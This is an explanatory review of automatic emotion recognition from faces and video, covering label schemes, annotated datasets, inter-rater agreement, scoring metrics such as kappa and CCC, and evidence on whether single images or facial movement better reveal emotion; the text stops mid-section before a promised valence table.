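# Machine recognition of emotion from nonverbal cues: single images, emotional shifts and group sentiment

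## What machines are asked to read, and how their answers are scored

Automatic emotion recognition uses computers to infer people's emotions from how they look, move and sound. It belongs to affective computing, the branch of computer science that deals with human feeling. Its advocates hope to use it in social robots, mental health care and software that adjusts to a user's mood. For most of the field's history, researchers built specialist classifiers, which are networks trained only to recognise expressions. More recently they have turned to multimodal models, which are large language models that also take images, video or sound as input.

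Machine recognition of emotion from nonverbal cues includes labeling the emotion on one face in a photograph, detecting that a person's emotion changed partway through a video, and estimating the mood of a group. Researchers use different inputs, labels and scores for each task, so a good result on photographs is weak evidence of good performance on the others.

### Kinds of emotion, and whose

Affect is the general word for feeling, covering both emotions and longer-lasting moods. The simplest way to record it is to pick a name from a list. The usual list goes back to the psychologist Paul Ekman and has six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), to which most datasets add "neutral". Other lists divide emotions differently. The survey *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-category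 list that separates amusement, awe, contentment and excitement.

Emotion can also be rated on scales instead of sorted into categories. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from calm to activated. Excitement and relaxation both have positive valence but differ in arousal. A slightly weaker smile can change the rating, while a category label stays the same until the face no longer counts as happy. The drawback is that anger and fear, both unpleasant and activated, get similar ratings. Some researchers add a third scale, dominance, for how much control a person seems to have.

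A third system labels facial movements rather than emotions. Each label, called an action unit, represents the movement of one facial muscle or muscle group, such as raising the lip corners. Inferring an emotion from these movements requires another rule, for example that raised cheeks plus raised lip corners mean happiness.

It also matters whether a label describes the emotion a person feels, displays or is perceived to have. A man who smiles politely at a joke that annoyed him feels irritation but displays happiness, and other people perceive happiness unless they know him well. *Automatic Recognition of Facial Displays of Unfelt Emotions* (2017) describes how researchers created this mismatch deliberately by having participants watch videos chosen to induce one emotion and then act out an opposite one for the camera. Psychologists disagree about how much a face reveals about what a person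 feels.

Nearly all reference labels, the answers against which researchers score a machine, record perceived emotion. *Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2023) makes this point about current emotion datasets in general. The reasons are mostly practical. *DFEW* (Jiang, Zong and colleagues, 2020) contains 16,372 short clips from more than 1,500 films. Nobody can ask those actors what they felt, and the answer might have little to do with the scene. Even when people can report their own emotions, asking them takes longer and costs more, as *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) notes about people who write social media posts. *DFME* (2023), a dataset of micro-expressions (facial movements that last a fraction of a second), is one exception. Its seven annotators used action units, the filmed person's own report and the material that person had been watching.

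Self-reports are not a definitive measure of emotion either. For *K-EmoCon, a multimodal sensor dataset for continuous emotion recognition in naturalistic conversations*, Park, Cha and colleagues (2020) filmed 32 students debating in pairs. Each student then watched the recordings and rated their own and their partner's emotions for every five seconds, and five outsiders rated everyone. Agreement between the three sets of ratings was generally low. The debate probably encouraged students to hide what they felt, and rating themselves from video of their own faces may have pushed them towards an observer's view. Park and colleagues suggest that "there may not be a ground truth for emotions", since people conceal feelings, overlook them, or struggle to put them into words.

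The word "felt" can also mislead. Sekiavandi, Dixen and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Face-to-Face Emotion Communication*, use it for the feeling a video causes in the viewer. Their participants watched actors and rated, on 9-point scales, both the emotion they thought each actor expressed and their own reaction. In this report, "felt" means the feeling of the person on screen.

### One clip, several tasks

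An invented six-second clip shows four people in a meeting. Ana is smiling at something Ben has just said. At three seconds Dev slides a sheet of figures across the table, and Ana's smile begins to fade. By four and a half seconds her face is neutral. Throughout the clip, Ben smiles and Chloe and Dev look neutral.

| Task | Input | Output for the meeting clip |
|---|---|---|
| Static classification | One frame of Ana | "Happiness" at second 1, "neutral" at second 5 |
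| Dynamic recognition, one label | All six seconds of Ana | "Happiness" or "neutral" |
| Dynamic recognition, running score | All six seconds of Ana | Valence of 8, 8, 8, 6, 5, 5, one reading per second on a scale from 1 to 9 |
| Emotional shift | All six seconds of Ana | Change: yes. Before: happiness. After: neutral. Moment: 4.5 seconds |
| Group sentiment | All four people | "Positive" at the start, "neutral" by the end |

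Both answers in the first row are correct, and the one a system should give depends on which frame someone chose. The second row is harder, and annotators would probably disagree about it because each word leaves out half of what happened.

The table's definition of the moment of change comes from *EmoTrans* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well multimodal models follow changes of emotion. Its annotators mark the earliest moment at which the new state is visible, so Ana's shift falls at 4.5 seconds even though her valence starts dropping at 3. *EmoTrans* also counts a shift only when the person crosses from one category to another. If Ana's grin had shrunk to a faint smile, her valence might have gone from 8 to 6, and the correct answer to "did her emotion change?" would still have been no.

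The group label describes four people with one word. Researchers define a group's mood in more than one way, so the label for this clip could depend on the definition.

### How the clip reaches a multimodal model

A language model works on tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, so video has to be converted into tokens too. Software first selects some of the frames. An encoder, a network that turns images into lists of numbers, processes them, and a connector converts the result into the format of the language model's tokens. *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (Shou, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest connector as a small network that projects the encoder's output to the right size, and a more elaborate kind as one that uses a set of learned queries to extract information from it. The model receives the visual tokens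 alongside the tokens of the question and generates its answer one token at a time (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models*). Some models accept a whole video file, while others take only a sequence of sampled frames. At 30 frames a second the meeting clip has 180 frames, but at one sample a second the model gets only six. Ana's fade takes a second and a half, so only one or two of those samples would catch it in progress, and a half-second expression could fall between samples and never reach the model.

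Specialist classifiers also drop frames. Jiang and colleagues cropped each clip to the face and resampled it to 16 frames, which would leave about one frame every 0.4 seconds of the meeting clip.

### How people make the labels

The most common method is to have people vote on the correct label. For DFEW, Jiang and colleagues hired twelve trained annotators and had ten of them label each clip with one of seven categories. A clip kept a single label only if more than six of the ten chose it. That left 12,059 clips in the single-label set and excluded the other 4,313, about a quarter, so scores on this set only measure performance on clips that annotators largely agreed on. DFEW is still in use, for example in building the video expression recogniser in *OpenAHBU* (2026), a toolkit for analysing facial behaviour.

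In *MAFW* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), eleven annotators could give a clip several of eleven categories, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues started from the majority vote, then alternately estimated the likely true labels and each annotator's error rates for each emotion until both settled. They discarded the unreliable labels and kept a category only if at least half of the annotators had chosen it with a mean confidence of at least 0.5. Even after this cleaning, consistency ranged from 0.961 for happiness to 0.498 for disappointment, on a measure whose maximum is 1.

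Raters score valence and arousal as numbers. In one collection of more than 500 YouTube videos, three raters did this frame by frame with a joystick. Others, like the students in the debates, rate at fixed intervals. Researchers usually combine the ratings into one reference track by averaging or by vote, but people use scales differently, and one rater's 3 may be another's 4. Park and colleagues therefore subtracted each rater's most frequent value before measuring agreement, to compare changes in the ratings rather than their absolute levels.

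How far do raters agree? The raw percentage is a poor guide, because people who mostly answer "neutral" will often agree by accident. Kappa corrects for that:

κ = (P − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance and equals (P − Pe) / (1 − Pe). P is the proportion of rater pairs that agree, averaged over clips, and Pe is the proportion that would agree by chance given how often raters use each label. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose 90% of all votes are "neutral" and 10% are "happiness". Chance agreement is then 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. If the raters agree 85% of the time, kappa is only 0.03 / 0.18, about 0.17. Cohen's kappa is for two raters and Fleiss's is for more. *Toward Affective XAI* (2021) sets out a convention in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial".

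Jiang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.70 for all of DFEW and 0.63 for the clips that kept a single label. The two figures may be the wrong way round, since removing the contested clips ought to raise agreement. Either value counts as substantial, but annotators can still disagree considerably about a clip that gets a single label. If seven annotators vote "happiness" and three vote "neutral", the clip is labeled "happiness", yet only 24 of the 45 possible pairs of annotators agree.

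Selection also affects kappa. Hu and colleagues began with about 15,000 videos and kept 1,000, all of which had unanimous agreement among three annotators on whether an emotion changed. On those videos they report a kappa of 0.893 for the emotion before the change, 0.857 for the emotion after it, and 0.750 for the pair. These figures are high partly because the selection had already removed the harder videos.

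Disagreement among raters limits what a machine's score can mean. For *AffectNet*, a collection of face images, Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017) had twelve annotators label 450,000 images, one annotator per image, and gave 36,000 of them to a second annotator as a check. The two annotators agreed on 60.7% of these, choosing among eleven options that included "uncertain" and "no face". Where they disagreed, Mollahosseini and colleagues kept the label that matched the search term used to find the image, if either annotator had chosen it, and otherwise picked one of the two labels at random. By their figures, random picks, which no system can predict, decided more than a quarter of the reference labels in this double-labelled test set.

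A machine can score above 60.7%, the rate at which two human labelers agreed, by giving the most popular answer. If 70% of people call a face happy and 30% call it neutral, two people chosen at random agree on it 58% of the time. A machine that always answers "happy" matches a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, without any better insight into the face. The reference label records what somebody perceived, so even perfect accuracy would show only that a machine predicts observers' answers, not that the observers were right about the person.

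The limit is tighter for some labels than for others. Kim and Wallraven (2021), in *Label quality in AffectNet*, picked 800 AffectNet images that looked confusing and had 13 people relabel them. Of the 10,400 new votes, 83% differed from the original label. Choosing confusing images inflates that figure, so it does not apply to AffectNet as a whole. On the same faces, the average correlation between raters was 0.865 for valence, 0.550 for the categories and 0.468 for arousal.

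### The scores

Accuracy is the share of answers that match the reference label. Accuracy alone can make a program look better than it is, because labels are rarely spread evenly, so the first comparison to make is with the accuracy of always giving the same answer. In DFEW's single-label set, 22.46% of the clips are neutral, so a program that always answers "neutral" is 22.46% accurate. The problem is worse for questions with two possible answers. If 70% of clips contain a change of emotion, a program that always answers "yes" when asked whether the emotion changes is 70% accurate.

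Recall for one class is the share of that class's clips that the system labels correctly. Averaging recall over classes deals with the imbalance by giving every class the same weight, however rare it is. A system that always answers "neutral" has a recall of 1 for neutral and 0 for the other six classes, an average of 14.3%. Only 146 of the 12,059 DFEW clips show disgust. A classifier that labeled all of them anger and every other clip correctly would have an accuracy of 98.8% but an average recall of 85.7%. Papers on video expression often give both numbers, calling accuracy "weighted average recall" and the class average "unweighted average recall".

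Neither works for a running score, where the question is how closely one track follows another. The standard measure is the concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC:

CCC = 2ρσxσy / (σx² + σy² + (μx − μy)²)

Here x is the reference track and y is the prediction, μx and μy are their means, and σx and σy are their standard deviations. The Pearson correlation, ρ, measures how consistently the two tracks rise and fall together, regardless of their level and scale. The CCC runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 only when the tracks are identical.

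Take a reference track of 4, 5, 6 and a prediction of 6, 7, 8. The prediction rises in step with the reference, so ρ is 1. It is also two points too high throughout. The means are 5 and 7 and both variances are 2/3, so the numerator is 2 × 2/3, or 4/3, and the denominator is 2/3 + 2/3 + 4, or 16/3. The CCC is 0.25. (Some software divides by n − 1 instead of n when it computes variances, which here gives 0.33. On tracks with hundreds of readings the difference vanishes.)

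CCC also penalizes predictions that move too little. For the same reference, a prediction of 4.5, 5, 5.5 has the right shape and mean but only half the movement, and its CCC is 0.8. A flat 5, 5, 5 is never more than one point off and is closer at every reading than 6, 7, 8, but its CCC is 0 because it does not move with the reference. A system that always predicts the average therefore scores 0, which is appropriate for a measure meant for change.

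Competitions in predicting valence and arousal rank entries by the mean of the two CCCs, as *Mamba-VA* (2025) describes. The CCC can also measure agreement between two people. On the AffectNet images with two annotators, Mollahosseini and colleagues found a CCC of 0.821 for valence and 0.551 for arousal. They suspect that judging arousal is more subjective, especially from a still image. A model with an arousal CCC of 0.55 on those images would agree with one annotator about as well as the other annotator did.

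## The case for classifying a single image

The view that one photograph is enough to recognise an emotion rests on basic-emotion theory, which Paul Ekman developed from the 1960s onwards, much of it with Wallace Friesen. The theory holds that all people share a few emotions and that each has its own facial configuration, such as a wrinkled nose for disgust. If so, a picture of the configuration contains what an observer needs. Around 1970 Ekman and Friesen told short stories to Fore people in New Guinea, who had had little contact with Western media, and asked them to pick the photographed face that fitted each story. The Fore mostly picked the expected face, although they did not reliably tell fear from surprise. Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues (2026) note in their review *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* that machines still confuse these two emotions because their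 facial configurations overlap strongly.

Defenders of still images also point to the timing of expressions. An expression starts from a resting face, builds to a peak and fades. The muscles contract most at the peak, so the frames on either side mostly show weaker versions of the same configuration. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Static for Dynamic* that the photographs in large collections often capture these moments of strong emotion and can stand in for the key frames of a video. Some datasets reflect this idea. *OpenAHBU* describes one collection of 593 posed sequences from 123 people, each running from a neutral face to the peak, and another of single representative frames from film clips.

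Georgiou and colleagues define expression recognition as identifying what a face displays, and treat inferring what a person feels as a separate task. Under that definition, the case for classifying expressions from a single image does not depend on whether faces reveal feelings, which many psychologists doubt.

Classifying a single image works very well under good conditions. Wang (2026), in *Faces or Models?*, tested five published classifiers on 2,052 studio photographs of 171 adults, each posing five emotions and a neutral face. Human raters chose the intended expression 85% of the time for the younger adults. The best classifier scored 92.0% on the same faces, even though it was trained on photographs from the internet and could also answer "surprise", which was never the correct answer in this test.

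### Action units

Ekman and Friesen turned the theory into a notation, the Facial Action Coding System. A trained coder records which action units are present in a face and how strong each one is. The usual rule for turning units into emotions defines happiness as units 6 and 12 (cheeks and lip corners raised) and surprise as units 1, 2, 5 and 26 (inner and outer brows raised, upper eyelids raised, jaw dropped). Writing the rule down makes its weaknesses easier to find; for example, unit 26 also appears when someone says "ah".

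Expert coding is slow and expensive, so researchers train networks to detect action units. They score these detectors with F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real movements that the detector finds. The best detectors in Georgiou and colleagues' comparison reach 64.7% and 63.1% on the two standard collections. An emotion classifier built only on detected units would inherit those errors. Most current classifiers therefore predict an emotion directly from pixels, and some add action units or facial landmarks (the positions of points such as the eye corners) as extra information. The gain is small. On RAF-DB, a widely used image collection, a classifier called POSTER scores 92.05% with landmarks and 90.51% without them.

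### One frame through a classifier

Suppose Chloe asks "Are we sure?" just after the meeting clip ends, and someone freezes the video on the first vowel. Her jaw is down and her brows are slightly raised because she is asking a question. She is calm, and everyone in the room would call her expression neutral.

The software first runs a detector that scans the image and returns a box around her face. Wang used an old, simple detector, which found all 2,052 studio faces. Faces are harder to find when the head is turned, a hand covers part of the face or the light is poor, and researchers generally use neural networks for such images.

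In the next step, alignment, the software locates the eyes, rotates the image until they are level, crops it to a square and resizes it, often to 224 by 224 pixels. These adjustments can affect the result more than the expression does. When Wang left a wider margin around each face, the three classifiers trained on RAF-DB lost between 26 and 44 percentage points on young adults, and two of them stopped recognising happiness altogether. The two trained on AffectNet, a much larger collection of web photographs, changed by only about 5 points.

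A network then converts the cropped face into features, a list of numbers that summarises what is visible. All five of Wang's classifiers started from networks that other researchers had trained to recognise individual people, and were then trained on expressions. For Chloe, the features would reflect an open mouth, raised brows and no smile.

The final layer multiplies the features by learned weights to give one score per emotion, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

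p(i) = exp(s(i)) / Σ exp(s(j))

Here s(i) is the score for emotion i, and the sum runs over all seven. With invented scores for Chloe's frame, the result looks like this:

| | Surprise | Neutral | Fear | Happiness | Sadness | Anger | Disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Probability | 46% | 28% | 10% | 6% | 4% | 4% | 2% |

The classifier labels the face "surprise". It is working as designed, because an open mouth and raised brows are good evidence of surprise in a photograph taken to show an emotion. It has no category for talking, and its seven probabilities must add up to 100%, so it has to divide its confidence among emotions.

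Real recordings contain many such frames. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026), an audit of classifiers on children's faces, attributes part of the difficulty of spontaneous video to speech, which deforms the face more than the expression does. Less controlled still images are also harder to classify. The audited classifiers scored 66% to 96% on one set of posed studio portraits, and 49% to 64% on a more varied set that mixes open and closed mouths.

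Ignoring a classifier's low-probability answers is useful only if its probabilities match how often it is right. Wang measured the average gap between each classifier's confidence and its accuracy. For classifiers trained on AffectNet, the gap was between 3 and 6 percentage points at every age. For those trained on RAF-DB, it was between 10 and 20 points on young faces and as much as 33 on older ones.

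### The image collections and their scores

Most static classifiers learn from a handful of collections:

| Collection | Size | Source | Labels | Highest accuracy listed by Georgiou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | More than 1 million images, about 450,000 labelled by hand | Web image search | One annotator for most images | 68.37% (seven categories) |
| RAF-DB | About 30,000 images, 15,339 in the single-label set | Web photographs | About 40 annotators per image | 92.57% |
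| FERPlus | 35,887 greyscale images, 48 by 48 pixels | An earlier collection, relabelled | Distribution of several annotators' votes | 91.62% |

Mollahosseini and colleagues built AffectNet by searching Google, Bing and Yahoo for 1,250 emotion-related keywords in six languages. This method suits the theory of the peak expression, since a photograph found with such a keyword probably shows an emotion clearly. However, it underrepresents the ordinary, partly formed expressions that people show for most of a conversation.

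The 24-point difference between scores on AffectNet and RAF-DB reflects the test sets more than the classifiers. One of AffectNet's standard tests has 500 images in each of seven categories, so always giving the same answer scores only 14.3%. The 60.7% agreement between AffectNet's annotators also suggests that its labels are noisy. RAF-DB has cleaner labels, and its uneven mix of emotions raises overall accuracy. *Sparse Attention to Emotion* (2026) reports 90.51% overall accuracy for its classifier on RAF-DB but 84.96% when each emotion counts equally. Progress on RAF-DB has nearly stopped. Georgiou and colleagues found the five highest published scores within 0.52 points of each other, and suspect that disagreement among annotators limits accuracy.

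A classifier that scores well on one dataset can also do much worse on another. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier on RAF-DB that scored 92.21% there and 47.57% on AffectNet. Training on AffectNet gave 66.42% on AffectNet and 76.16% on RAF-DB. AffectNet's larger training set explains only some of this difference. When they cut it to 12,271 images, the size of RAF-DB's training set, the classifier still reached 61.40% on AffectNet and 69.13% on RAF-DB. A classifier evidently learns, in part, how one group of annotators labelled one kind of picture.

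General multimodal models score lower than the best specialised systems on these tasks. *UEmo-D1* (2026) compares the two kinds of system on four expression datasets that include both images and video. The paper's own model, built for emotion recognition, scored 66.8%, compared with 52.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 51.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI and Google now have stronger models than these two.

### Why image models spread to video

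An annotator can label a photograph at a glance, whereas a clip takes time to watch and may contain more than one expression. As a result, image collections are much larger. FERV39K, which Chen and colleagues describe as the largest video expression dataset when they wrote, has 38,935 clips, less than a tenth of AffectNet's hand-labelled images. They also measured slightly lower agreement among annotators for video, with a kappa of 0.50 on the DFEW film clips against 0.55 on FERPlus. (Their figure for DFEW is well below the 0.63 to 0.70 that its creators report.)

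The researchers first trained an image model on photographs from AffectNet, then froze it and adapted it to video by inserting small trainable modules, called adapters, between its layers. The adapters compare the same part of the face across the 16 frames sampled from each clip. Training on video changes only 9 million parameters, less than a tenth of the model.

On DFEW the adapted model reached 76.03% accuracy, compared with 69.25% for the best earlier model trained from labelled video alone and 74.43% for a model that first learned from more than a million unlabelled video clips. The adapted model also beat the model trained on unlabelled clips on FERV39K, by 52.56% to 52.07%, and on MAFW, by 57.37% to 54.31%. Much of the gain came from photographs of faces. When Chen and colleagues started the image model from general photographs and gave it only the AffectNet labels, accuracy on one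 DFEW test split dropped from 76.16% to 70.91%.

How much did the adapted model gain from seeing change? Chen and colleagues also tested a plain adapter, which retunes the features to film footage but does not connect one frame with another. These are the accuracies, with DFEW again measured on one split:

| Version | DFEW | FERV39K |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 68.60% | 46.03% |
| Plain adapter, frames processed separately | 72.40% | 50.91% |
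| Full adapter, frames compared | 76.16% | 52.56% |

An image model that treats a video as a set of separate images gets most of the way to the best score. About half of the improvement on DFEW and three quarters of it on FERV39K came without comparing frames. Comparing them added 3.76 points on DFEW and 1.65 on FERV39K. This is good evidence for the single-image view, at least on clips that carry one label each.

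However, photographs and video are not interchangeable as training data. In *Static for Dynamic*, Chen and colleagues trained one model on both at once, and the simple version did worse on video than training without the photographs. It improved only when they added modules that could specialise in one kind of input. It then reached 76.68% on DFEW, 53.65% on FERV39K and 58.44% on MAFW, gains of about a percentage point or less over the earlier method.

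### Right answers from visible teeth

A classifier can also reach the right answer through a shortcut that will not work elsewhere. In *Reading Smiles*, Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2025) looked for such shortcuts in ten multimodal models that had not been trained specifically to recognize emotion. They used 3,500 AffectNet images, 500 for each of seven categories, and one annotator marked whether the teeth were visible in each. They compared the models with a specialist classifier.

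GPT-4o, which the full score table lists as GPT-4o-mini, did best at 52.6%. The specialist scored 43.9%, and the weakest model scored 11.4%, below the 14.3% expected from guessing. Most models did better on faces with visible teeth. GPT-4o's average recall was 0.56 on those faces and 0.45 on the rest, and the specialist's was 0.46 and 0.39.

Visible teeth help separate happy faces from neutral ones in this kind of photograph. They appeared in 378 of the 500 happy faces and only 112 of the 500 neutral ones, so a rule that calls a face happy if it shows teeth and neutral otherwise would be right on 76.6% of those 1,000 images, with no understanding of smiles. Web collections contain many happy and neutral faces, so the rule improves accuracy in training. It fails on the full test, where only 22% of the 1,744 images showing teeth are happy. The others include snarls, grimaces and open-mouthed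 fear.

Tsangko and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to describe each face and to rate its valence and arousal on scales from −1 to 1. In a linear regression, the descriptions accounted for 72% of the variation in the model's valence ratings and 77% in its arousal ratings. Brows had the largest effect, with raised brows going with a valence 0.64 higher, apparently compared with furrowed ones. Raised brows are a crude cue to valence, since they also occur in surprise and fear. Reporting visible teeth added only 0.08 to valence and 0.16 to arousal.

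When GPT-4o reported teeth that were not visible, its average recall was 0.329, compared with 0.475 when it correctly reported teeth. It labelled most of the faces with misreported teeth as happy, including every one whose reference label was surprise. Tsangko and colleagues conclude that the model infers a smile from teeth and happiness from the smile.

The model may instead have recognised the smile first and then filled in the teeth that usually come with it, which would fit the data just as well. The requested answer format put the emotion before the teeth, so the model had already written "Happiness" when it got to the teeth. Accuracy in this group was still 61.4%, so most of these faces probably were happy ones with closed mouths. The drop in scores on faces without visible teeth is ambiguous too, because people who show their teeth are often making a stronger expression. Researchers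 would have to edit the teeth in or out of otherwise identical photographs to separate the explanations.

A correct label does not show which cue produced it. Two classifiers can both label Ana happy at second 1, one because her cheeks and lip corners are raised and the other because her teeth are showing. They will label Chloe differently if her teeth show only because she is talking.

### What a still image cannot contain

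A single frame doesn't show whether an expression is growing or fading. Ana's smile is half gone at about 3.75 seconds in the meeting clip, and a frame from that moment could look the same as one from a smile that is just beginning. A classifier would give both frames the same label, although a growing smile suggests that she liked what she saw and a fading one suggests that she did not.

A single image also omits speed and duration. A smile that vanishes in a fifth of a second can look the same halfway through as one that fades over two seconds. Half a second of video would make Chloe's open mouth easy to interpret, because it would show her jaw closing again for the next consonant. Psychologists have tested whether people read moving faces better than still ones, with mixed results. The peak argument does not make up for the missing timing, because it applies only once someone has found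 the peak, and finding it requires the surrounding frames.

A photograph of a stranger also doesn't show how that person normally looks. Wang's two AffectNet-trained classifiers recognised more than 90% of young adults' neutral faces but only 29.8% and 32.5% of older adults', and they classified most of the rest as sad or angry. Human raters were also less accurate on older adults' neutral faces, but only by 11 points. In a care home, errors like this would lead to reports of distress about residents who are resting.

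A neutral photograph of the same person is useful for classifying an expression. In one of Wang's tests, a simple program measured only how far 68 points on a face had moved from their positions in that person's neutral photograph, using no information about skin, wrinkles or teeth. After training on 36 people, it identified which of five posed emotions a face showed 87.1% of the time for young faces and 78.8% for older ones, where guessing would give 20%.

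Better training can fix some of this without a second picture. When Wang retrained only the final layer of each classifier on older faces, the gap between young and old shrank from 11–21 points to about 4 or less. But this corrects an average error for an age group. If a man's mouth turns down at rest, a classifier cannot determine from one photograph whether he is sad.

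## The case for reading change over time

A minute of video of the same man would show whether his mouth turned down when something happened or had been that way all along. Researchers who want machines to read change argue that a photograph leaves out part of the emotion itself. According to the review *Understanding the Relationship Between the Big Five Personality Traits*, most theories treat an emotion as a rapid process rather than a state. The person appraises an event (judges what it means for them), and their feelings, bodily reactions, urges to act and expressions then change together.

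Psychologist Klaus Scherer's component process model also predicts when the face moves. In the model, each judgement moves the face as soon as it is firm enough, and later judgements add their own movements. *Appraisals Generate Specific Configurations of Facial Muscle Movements in a Gambling Task* cites several experiments that support part of this, in which people frowned once they had judged that something blocked a goal. A woman handed a sheet of bad figures might raise her brows because she did not expect it, then frown a moment later when she reads the total. If the model is right, a photograph catches one stage of that sequence. An observer may still be able to name the emotion without seeing the whole sequence, so the case for reading change over time also depends on what people and machines gain from seeing faces move.

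### What movement adds

In their review *The role of facial movements in emotion recognition* (*Nature Reviews Psychology*, 2023), the psychologist Eva Krumhuber and colleagues conclude that moving faces carry information that still images lack, such as the direction, speed and quality of a movement.

Direction means whether an expression is appearing or fading. Palumbo and Jellema (2013), in *Beyond Face Value*, made clips in which a joyful or angry face turned neutral in about a quarter of a second, and asked students to rate the final face. The students judged the same neutral face to be slightly angry after joy and slightly happy after anger. The bias disappeared when the final face belonged to someone else, and it survived a blank screen of 0.4 seconds, which is evidence against a visual after-effect like the green patch people see after staring at red. Palumbo and Jellema suspect that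 viewers anticipate where the person's mood is heading. Viewers of the meeting clip might therefore see Ana's neutral face as mildly displeased, although a photograph of that moment would show no displeasure. They could be wrong, because the experiment used computer blends of posed photographs and so could not test whether such impressions match a person's actual mood.

The speed of facial movement is also a cue to emotion. Sowden, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Movement Kinematics in Facial Emotion Expression Production and Recognition*, filmed 42 students who watched videos chosen to make them happy, angry or sad and then posed the same emotions. Software tracked 68 points on each face. Happy expressions moved fastest, sad ones slowest, and angry ones in between. The researchers then reduced films of four actors speaking a bland sentence to moving dots and played them at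 50%, 100% and 150% of the original speed. Faster playback made happiness and anger easier to recognise, and slower playback did the same for sadness. A second group of 41 people showed the same pattern.

However, a machine could not apply a single rule about speed, because fast eyebrow movements went with anger when the students posed or reacted to a video, but with happiness when they spoke to communicate an emotion.

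People also use the order of muscle movements to recognize emotion. Sowden and colleagues describe work by Jack and colleagues, who showed participants faces with many patterns of action units and asked which emotion each one expressed. Switching the order of the units that marked an emotion made people worse at identifying it. The order also varied between cultures. East Asian participants used early movement around the eyes to represent intensity, and Western participants did not.

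*The Temporal Dynamics of Facial Expressions* (Krumhuber, 2016) reports that people found smiles less genuine when they appeared quickly or vanished abruptly. In a simulated job interview, participants judged candidates with slower smiles more competent. These experiments measured how smiles looked to observers, and people can presumably learn to fake a slow smile.

### When movement helps people, and when it does not

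Movement adds little when a strong expression is clearly visible. Richoz, Stacchi and colleagues (2024), in *Recognizing facial expressions of emotion amid noise*, showed 71 young adults one-second clips of eight actors, each moving from a neutral face to the peak of an expression, and stills of the peak frame for the same length of time. Participants recognised 69.6% of the stills and 70.3% of the moving faces. Movement raised accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for surprise and 2.2 for happiness, but lowered it by 6.8 for fear.

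The researchers then hid the faces in varying amounts of visual noise. The advantage of movement peaked at 33.8 points when only 18.6% of the image signal remained, and it disappeared at about 37%. At that peak, the advantage was 58 points for happiness and 12 for fear. Some of it may have come from the face standing out against noise that stayed fixed during each clip, rather than from the way the expression developed.

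Motion also helps people recognize subtle expressions. In *Deciphering the Enigmatic Face* (2005), Ambadar and colleagues tested whether this is only because a video contains more pictures than a photograph. They compared single stills, series of stills, moving faces, and clips with only the first and last frames. Dobs, Bülthoff and Schultz explain in *Use and Usefulness of Dynamic Face Stimuli for Face Perception Studies* (2018) that recognition fell to the level of a single still when visual masks between the frames removed the sense of motion but kept the pictures. A second experiment suggested that motion helped by making people notice the change.

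Most of these comparisons use a still from the peak of the expression. *Human and machine recognition of dynamic and static facial expressions* (2023) also tested other frames. The researchers ran FACET, a commercial program, on every frame of 162 videos of the six basic emotions. From each video they extracted the frame that FACET scored highest for each emotion, which gave 972 stills. In a video of surprise, the "target" frame was the one that scored highest for surprise, and the other five were those that scored highest for anger, fear and so on. A first group of 154 people rated only stills. A second group of 303 people rated stills from 48 of the videos and then the videos themselves.

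The study reports its results as odds ratios. The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, and a ratio above 1 means the item named first had higher odds.

| Comparison | FACET, 162 videos | People, 48 videos |
|---|---|---|
| Target frame against non-target frames | 40.7 | 7.4 |
| Video against non-target frames | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Video against target frame | 0.16 | 0.82 (no reliable difference) |

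If people were right half the time on a video's non-target frames, an odds ratio of 6.1 would mean they were right 86% of the time on the video. People therefore did about as well with a good still as with the video, and much worse with a poor one. Each additional still that people classified correctly raised their odds of a correct answer on the video by 143%, so stills and videos share much of their information.

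The design favoured the target frame because the researchers used the correct answer to choose it. A system analysing a meeting would not be told to look for the most surprised frame. FACET also scores frames one at a time, so its results on video do not show whether a machine benefits from motion. The human participants all saw the stills before the videos, so practice may have helped them with the videos.

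The researchers also measured what made the emotion in a frame easy to recognise. Prototypicality was how closely the detected action units matched the textbook pattern for the emotion. Ambiguity was the entropy of FACET's six emotion probabilities, which is high when several emotions are about equally likely. Complexity was the average probability that each of 20 action units was present, whichever emotion they belonged to. Target frames were more prototypical than the others (64 against 37), less ambiguous (30 against 47) and slightly more complex (28 against 25). Prototypicality and ambiguity were more important for FACET's recognition than for people's, while complexity was more important for people's. FACET was also more accurate than people on both kinds of still, although the videos came from standardised collections that suit such programs.

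*A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* reports that more than 75% of spontaneous expressions of the basic emotions do not follow the textbook pattern. People classify 15% to 65% of such expressions correctly, and software 50% to 70%. The laboratory evidence suggests that movement should help most with expressions like these.

Movement may also help machines more with some emotions than others. Li and Sereno (2025), in *Using Neural Networks to Better Understand Static and Dynamic Components*, trained four networks on 16-frame clips from seven categories. Two networks saw the frames themselves, and two saw only optical flow, a map of how each part of the picture moves between frames. In each pair, one network saw the sequence in order and the other saw it shuffled. Shuffled flow keeps each small movement (local motion) but loses the overall course of the expression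 (global motion). Local motion helped with sadness and anger, and global motion with surprise and happiness. Disgust and fear gained less. Surprise and happiness are also the two emotions that Richoz and colleagues found easier to recognize in motion even without noise. The result comes from a workshop abstract that gives no accuracies, so the gains could be small.

### Labelling a clip

Suppose Ana's clip runs backwards, so that she starts with a neutral face and breaks into a smile. These are the valence readings for both versions, on the same scale from 1 to 9:

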